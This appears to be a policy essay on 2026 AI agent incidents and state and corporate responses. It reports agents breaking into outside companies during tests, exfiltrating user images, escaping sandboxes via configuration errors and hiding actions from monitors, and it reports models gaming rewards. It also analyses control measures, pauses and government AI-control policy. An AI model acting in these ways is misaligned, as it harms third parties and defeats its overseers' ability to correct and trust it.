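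Sözcü also reports that agents copied 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites. OpenAI couldn't warn the users, because it had removed the information that linked the images to their accounts.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In all three cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model copied and deleted data belonging to a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed.

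The earliest of these three cases was from April. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, but was still trying to reach one of them. The other two had not noticed the break-ins. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, so that victim went at least six months without being told.

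### What the developers gave up

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It also locked away the model chiefly responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI later said it had restarted it on 28 August.

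OpenAI said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring uses about one unit of computing power for every five it covers. However, Fortune (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

Later that month, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, the company tested whether teams of AI agents could escape its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

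On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risk, described more weaknesses, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers hadn't verified this.

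OpenAI also cancelled a planned model release after testing, according to reports mentioned in Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic made some of its sacrifices before anyone knew about the break-ins. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards, for instance by piling on disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the sets of practice tasks its models learn from, for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Also in April, it began moving about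 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features.

| When | What the developer gave up | What it knew about harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: three days of training | Its January break-in was still undiscovered |
| From April | Anthropic: a month of changes to training environments, and the usual work of about 150 engineers | Its break-ins were still undiscovered |
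| July and August | OpenAI: two weeks of some training, and a delay to its largest run | The Hugging Face attack was public |
| July and August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests, and several weeks of higher-risk training | It had found its own break-ins |
| September | OpenAI: 11 days of training on its most capable models | Its agents had affected many organisations |
| September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its agents had affected many organisations |

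### How far the developers' own losses explain this

The companies may have held systems back because disobedience made the systems less valuable. Anthropic's measures in February and April are the best evidence for this, because no outsider had complained and a model that cheats on its practice tasks is a worse product.

Disobedience also harmed OpenAI directly. Its agents knocked out an internal service and took control of one of its research clusters. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack already had the answer they needed for the test, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring required more. They used a lot of computing power without improving their scores.

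Fixing ordinary cheating may also help prevent attacks on outsiders. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems to get a better score. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. This supports the hope that developers can learn from early, visible failures how to prevent rarer ones, although Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

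Anthropic also reports that in a simulation based on one of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. But even a much lower rate would be alarming in a system that an army relied on.

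The persistence behind the attacks is also useful, which is a difficulty for this reading. In July, OpenAI described an internal model that could work towards a goal for a long time through repeated attempts. Earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, but this one often looked for a way around it. During the Hugging Face attack, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up on hard problems, so a developer can't just train the persistence away and has to spend resources on getting the model to stop when it should.

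### How far outside pressure explains it

The other explanation is that the companies acted because outsiders had been hurt and the companies feared regulation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Most of the costs in the table fit this explanation better. OpenAI had signs of trouble from late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. OpenAI paused training only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

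The companies were also better at protecting themselves than at protecting others. The alert that exposed OpenAI's agents on 19 July concerned credentials for one of OpenAI's own services. No similar safeguard had stopped the agents while they were inside Hugging Face. Anthropic's security work in the spring covered its models, its customers' data and its internal network. Anthropic says the work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that is where all four break-ins happened.

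This is roughly what one would expect from a developer that considers only its own losses. It could also be an honest oversight, since Anthropic didn't know that its partner's tests could reach the internet. But developers look hardest for faults where they expect to lose most, and neither company seems to have expected to lose much from an attack on a third party.

Members of Congress then pressed Anthropic for answers. In a letter of 2 September, the Democratic congressman Casar (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had started reviewing its tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would have detected the break-ins.

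Competition may weaken even a company's motive to prevent its own losses. According to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, OpenAI staff warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily learn the company's secrets. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Theft would have hurt OpenAI itself, so indifference to other people's losses can't explain the neglect. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security, and in August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

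OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits both readings. Businesses won't pay much for an agent that exceeds its authority, and another scandal would have been very damaging. OpenAI also had less to lose by holding the model back because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Knowing whether OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally would help. If it did, it presumably found the model useful despite the fault and withheld it because of what might happen outside the company. If it stopped, it probably thought the model was a danger to the company too.

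The September pause is slightly better evidence of a private motive, because OpenAI stopped its most important work over an escape it had already contained. But by then Congress and the press were watching closely.

Developers seem to have improved training and protected their own systems out of self-interest. Outside pressure probably accounts for most of the delay after July.

### From a company to a state

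A state might behave differently from a company because it faces different costs. Suppose a pause would cost a developer 10, but would save it 6 by making its AI more useful and protecting its own systems, and another 8 by avoiding lost customers, lawsuits and new regulation. A company would pause, because 14 is more than 10. A state that raced in secret and escaped the outside penalties would save only 6, so it would carry on. But if disobedience would do twice as much damage to the state as to the company, the pause would save the state 12, and it would pause too.

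Publicity also mattered a great deal in 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI then admitted responsibility, and that admission prompted Anthropic to look for and find its own break-ins. A military programme whose agents had broken into a foreign company would probably keep this secret, so other programmes would not learn to check for the same fault.

Companies control much of what outsiders learn, and a government can control more because it can classify the whole subject. OpenAI set the terms of METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face attack, and the review covered roughly the week of the breach. Anthropic has promised METR wider access, including to its employees. Abdullahi notes in *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* that companies have considerable room to decide what to disclose until there are clearer standards.

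In some respects a state has more reason to be careful than a company does. A powerful rival might retaliate if the state's AI harmed it, whereas OpenAI's agents mainly caused embarrassment and clean-up work. A government also doesn't need to please investors, and it could order all the developers on its territory to stop at the same time, so none would lose ground to the others.

A government couldn't give that order to its foreign rival, and it might not know how far ahead or behind the rival was. Companies can at least test the products their competitors sell. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that different parties will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power. A government that feared its rival was close might therefore refuse even an 11-day pause, when in fact its lead was easily large enough to pause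 safely.

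## What governments say and spend on AI control

AI companies gave up days or weeks of training in 2026. Governments have mostly issued statements, which are weak evidence that they want control, because a leader can praise human control of AI without changing anything. An order to officials is stronger evidence because they have to act on it. A budget is stronger still, because money spent on alignment can't be spent on anything else. But a racing state usually has less time to spare than money, since its rival may use any delay to get ahead. A state that accepts delay must therefore either want control quite badly or doubt that it is in a race.

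None of these kinds of public evidence covers secret programmes. Public budgets also understate a country's effort if companies do the alignment work and the government buys the result.

### America's plan to make AI predictable

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, under the heading "Winning the Race". Most of it is about removing regulation, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. One short passage is about interpretability, control and robustness. Its premise is that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to predict and so hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

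The plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a programme on these problems. DARPA would have help from two civilian bodies, the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government.

The plan's reason for the research is that America could then make fuller use of AI in national security, which is almost exactly the private-good argument. But the plan included no budget for the programme and no request that any agency wait for results before using AI more widely.

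### The Pentagon's order to hurry

Six months later, the Department of War (2026) took the opposite position in a strategy memo to its senior leaders. Secretary Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He didn't define alignment, and he could have meant agreement among offices, because much of the memo is about bureaucratic delay. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes him to mean the alignment of AI systems, which is the more natural reading. It also reports that the Navy has adopted the same trade-off in its own AI strategy.

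The orders around that sentence favour speed on either reading. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that the department must eliminate. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. The memo orders a benchmark for "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning, but none for how reliably a model obeys. Its classified annexes may contain more on this.

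Khlaaf and Myers West had warned in 2025 that talk of an arms race would lead the military to lower its safety standards. Under one of those standards, MIL-STD-882, engineers must eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the rest. The standard is not a statute, so the new board could presumably waive it.

Hegseth's trade-off may be reasonable for today's models. A model that occasionally garbles a supply report does limited damage, and an army that waited for a perfect model would never use one. But the memo doesn't say how capable a system would have to be before the trade-off changed. It also calls for AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). According to The Decoder, the department's main AI platform grew from 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 to 1.5 million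 in June 2026.

The memo requires the Pentagon's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", a demand that later led to the department's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon is evidently willing to work to get an AI that doesn't refuse its orders, but it won't wait long to find out whether that AI would fail in a rare emergency.

### President Trump and the White House Accord

In mid-September, President Trump said that reining in AI required only a smart president, according to a New York Times report that Rendall and colleagues cite. Later that month he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

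On 29 September, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, including today's. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

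The Accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of protection:

| Layer | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Controls | Monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor | Checks the controls independently |
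| Board committee | Oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor |

The summer's incidents probably did much to prompt the clause about break-ins. If so, this is another case of a visible failure leading to a response to that failure.

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", in remarks quoted in ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government doesn't appoint the auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so companies could choose lenient auditors. Companies also don't have to publish the results. The signatories said only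 that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The Accord also leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes. Gan concludes that it could reduce the risk of catastrophe but wouldn't slow the race, because a company still gains just as much by speeding up. In Gan's model, if the audits made safety research 25% more productive and the companies kept to their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk would fall only to 66%. A law that made the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this unless it also limited speed. Gan's model can't show how well the audits would work, and they may be worth having even if the race continues.

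The Accord does more for safety than the Pentagon's memo, but it commits companies to act, and the government promised almost nothing itself. The Accord doesn't require the Pentagon to read an audit before deploying a model.

### What "controllable" means in Chinese

China's leaders talk about controlling AI more often than America's do. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls on developers to make AI more explainable and ensure it always remains under human control. He used much the same words with President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

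It is easy to read too much into this, because the Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, has at least three uses.

The first use is close to alignment and means that people can direct the system and stop it. The second means independence from foreign suppliers. In the phrase *zizhu kekong*, usually translated as "independent and controllable", a controllable chip is one whose supply the US government can't cut off. In the 2010s, foreign companies complained about Chinese rules that used a similar phrase, "secure and controllable", because they feared the rules would push banks to buy domestic equipment. The third use is political and means that a chatbot doesn't embarrass the Communist Party. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that threatens the state.

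Xi used the word "controllable" in two of these ways at a Politburo study session in April 2025. He called for independent and controllable AI hardware and software, and he also said AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. The first demand is about overcoming American export controls and would help China race. The second could include preventing a loss of control, and he paired it with calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. How often Chinese leaders say "controllable" is therefore a poor measure of how much they worry about misaligned AI.

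The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, treats loss of control as a separate danger and makes preventing it one of its principles. It also says that humans should make the final decisions. Chinese officials have clearly thought about the problem, but the framework is guidance that developers don't have to follow.

In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. He found that many experts worried the systems were not trustworthy enough for war and doubted that the army had good enough data and networks. The army belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state, so a weapon that ignored orders would be a political danger as well as a military one. This gives Chinese leaders a strong private motive to make AI weapons obedient. But the articles also treat AI as central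 to future wars, and an expert who complains about unreliable AI may be asking for money to build more of it.

Chinese officials were less reassuring in private. At talks with American officials in Switzerland in 2024, they dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four people who attended. Only months earlier, Xi's initiative had called for permanent human control. The Chinese officials may have been dismissive simply because they distrusted the Americans who raised the subject.

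### Britain pays for alignment without racing

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that tested Astra, dates from 2023 and also funds alignment research. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million for grants. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with help from companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. AISI had by then chosen about 60 projects in eight countries. A separate British agency, ARIA, committed £59 million to research on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety.

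Britain isn't building superintelligence and has little prospect of winning a race to it. This makes public money for alignment easier to spend, because no minister has to choose between an alignment grant and beating China, and British researchers don't take computing power from a national programme. If the desire for obedient weapons drove this kind of spending, one would expect the racing states to spend the most and Britain to wait and buy what they produced.

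Britain also gains from its spending on AISI, whose expertise gives the government early access to American models and a say in discussions where it would otherwise have little influence. This spending produces both public and private benefits, but the private part is knowledge and influence more than an AI that obeys the British government.

### What the money buys

No government publishes a total for alignment. The following figures are the closest available, and they count very different things.

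| Spending | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISI | About $10 million for 2026 | Testing and standards for many risks, including misuse |
| United States: Pentagon request for autonomous systems | $13.4 billion for 2026 | Mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with some software |
| Britain: AISI | About £66 million a year | Tests and research on misuse as well as loss of control |
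| Britain: Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Alignment grants, partly paid for by companies and charities |
| Britain: extra public computing | £1 billion by 2030 | Computers for AI research of all kinds |
| China: national AI investment fund | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Investment in the AI industry over several years |

The Pentagon requested about $1,300 for autonomous systems for every dollar that CAISI received. This ratio exaggerates the gap between spending on capability and spending on control, because the request includes drone airframes, which aren't AI research, and CAISI's budget leaves out some reliability work funded by DARPA and the armed forces. But even if the United States spends 100 times CAISI's budget on control, the total would be $1 billion, less than a tenth of the request for autonomous systems.

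Britain's ratio is much less lopsided. If the government spends the £1 billion for computing evenly over five years, that is £200 million a year, about three times AISI's budget. But much of AISI's work is on dangers other than misalignment, such as people using AI to plan cyberattacks.

China has no comparable public figure for alignment spending. Its universities and companies research alignment, and several institutions together formed a counterpart to AISI in 2025, but nobody outside China seems to know how much the state pays them.

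Private money makes the imbalance larger. In his memo, Hegseth counts on the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that companies are investing in American AI, most of which goes on chips and data centres. Those companies also pay for most alignment research. Some of that research also makes models more useful, so it counts as spending on both alignment and capability. A government could reasonably leave such research to companies, but it has less excuse for neglecting research on rare failures.

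These sums are also far smaller than Jones's figures would justify on purely selfish grounds. His minimum, 1% of American GDP, is about 30,000 times CAISI's budget.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi first discussed the dangers of AI at length in November 2023, near San Francisco. Talks in Switzerland followed and went badly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the two presidents agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

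Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model then alarmed both governments because it could break into computer systems. This is some evidence that states take control more seriously as AI becomes more dangerous, although the governments mostly feared what someone could do with Mythos, not that it would disobey.

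In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They couldn't agree on a name for the talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the incident channel wouldn't slow either side down. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. A government can't warn anyone about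 a break-in it hasn't heard of, and the company responsible may not know about it right away either. OpenAI needed more than a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

A warning would help the sender as well as the victim, because it might prevent retaliation for an accident. But a government that had attacked on purpose would send the same message.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would contribute to safety in both countries without requiring either to slow down.

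Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Both sides also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders at the same gathering that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

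Each leader already wanted humans to make the big military decisions, so they gave up little by making the Shenzhen promise. It could still reduce the danger of an accidental war if both sides keep it, but neither can easily check whether the other does, and "major" can be interpreted in many ways. Involving humans also doesn't make an AI aligned. An officer who approves an AI's plan in thirty seconds is involved in the decision, but he won't notice if the AI has left out the facts that would have made him refuse.

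### Whether any state has accepted delay

No government is publicly known to have held back a more capable AI to make it easier to control. The pauses of 2026 were the companies' own decisions.

China is the closest example of a government accepting delay to control AI, though the aim was to control what chatbots say. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after it had official approval. The government made developers wait even though OpenAI's ChatGPT was already famous and China was behind, because it wanted to be sure that chatbots wouldn't say the wrong things about the Party. This supports part of the private-good argument, since rulers accepted delay to prevent a failure that was easy to see and would have hurt them directly. But the rules covered services for the public, so they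 don't apply to a secret military programme, and Baidu could go on improving its model while it waited.

The Pentagon has also accepted small delays. A directive it revised in 2023 requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent, as it usually will be in a race.

The department gave up more when it broke with Anthropic, because Anthropic supplied some of the best models available. They split over who decides how the military uses an AI, and the department had other suppliers.

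The US government has been more willing to slow China down. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China threatened to retaliate. Such controls reduce American companies' sales, which the government is clearly willing to accept for a longer lead. That lead could give it time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but neither Hegseth's memo nor the Accord commits anyone to use the time that way.
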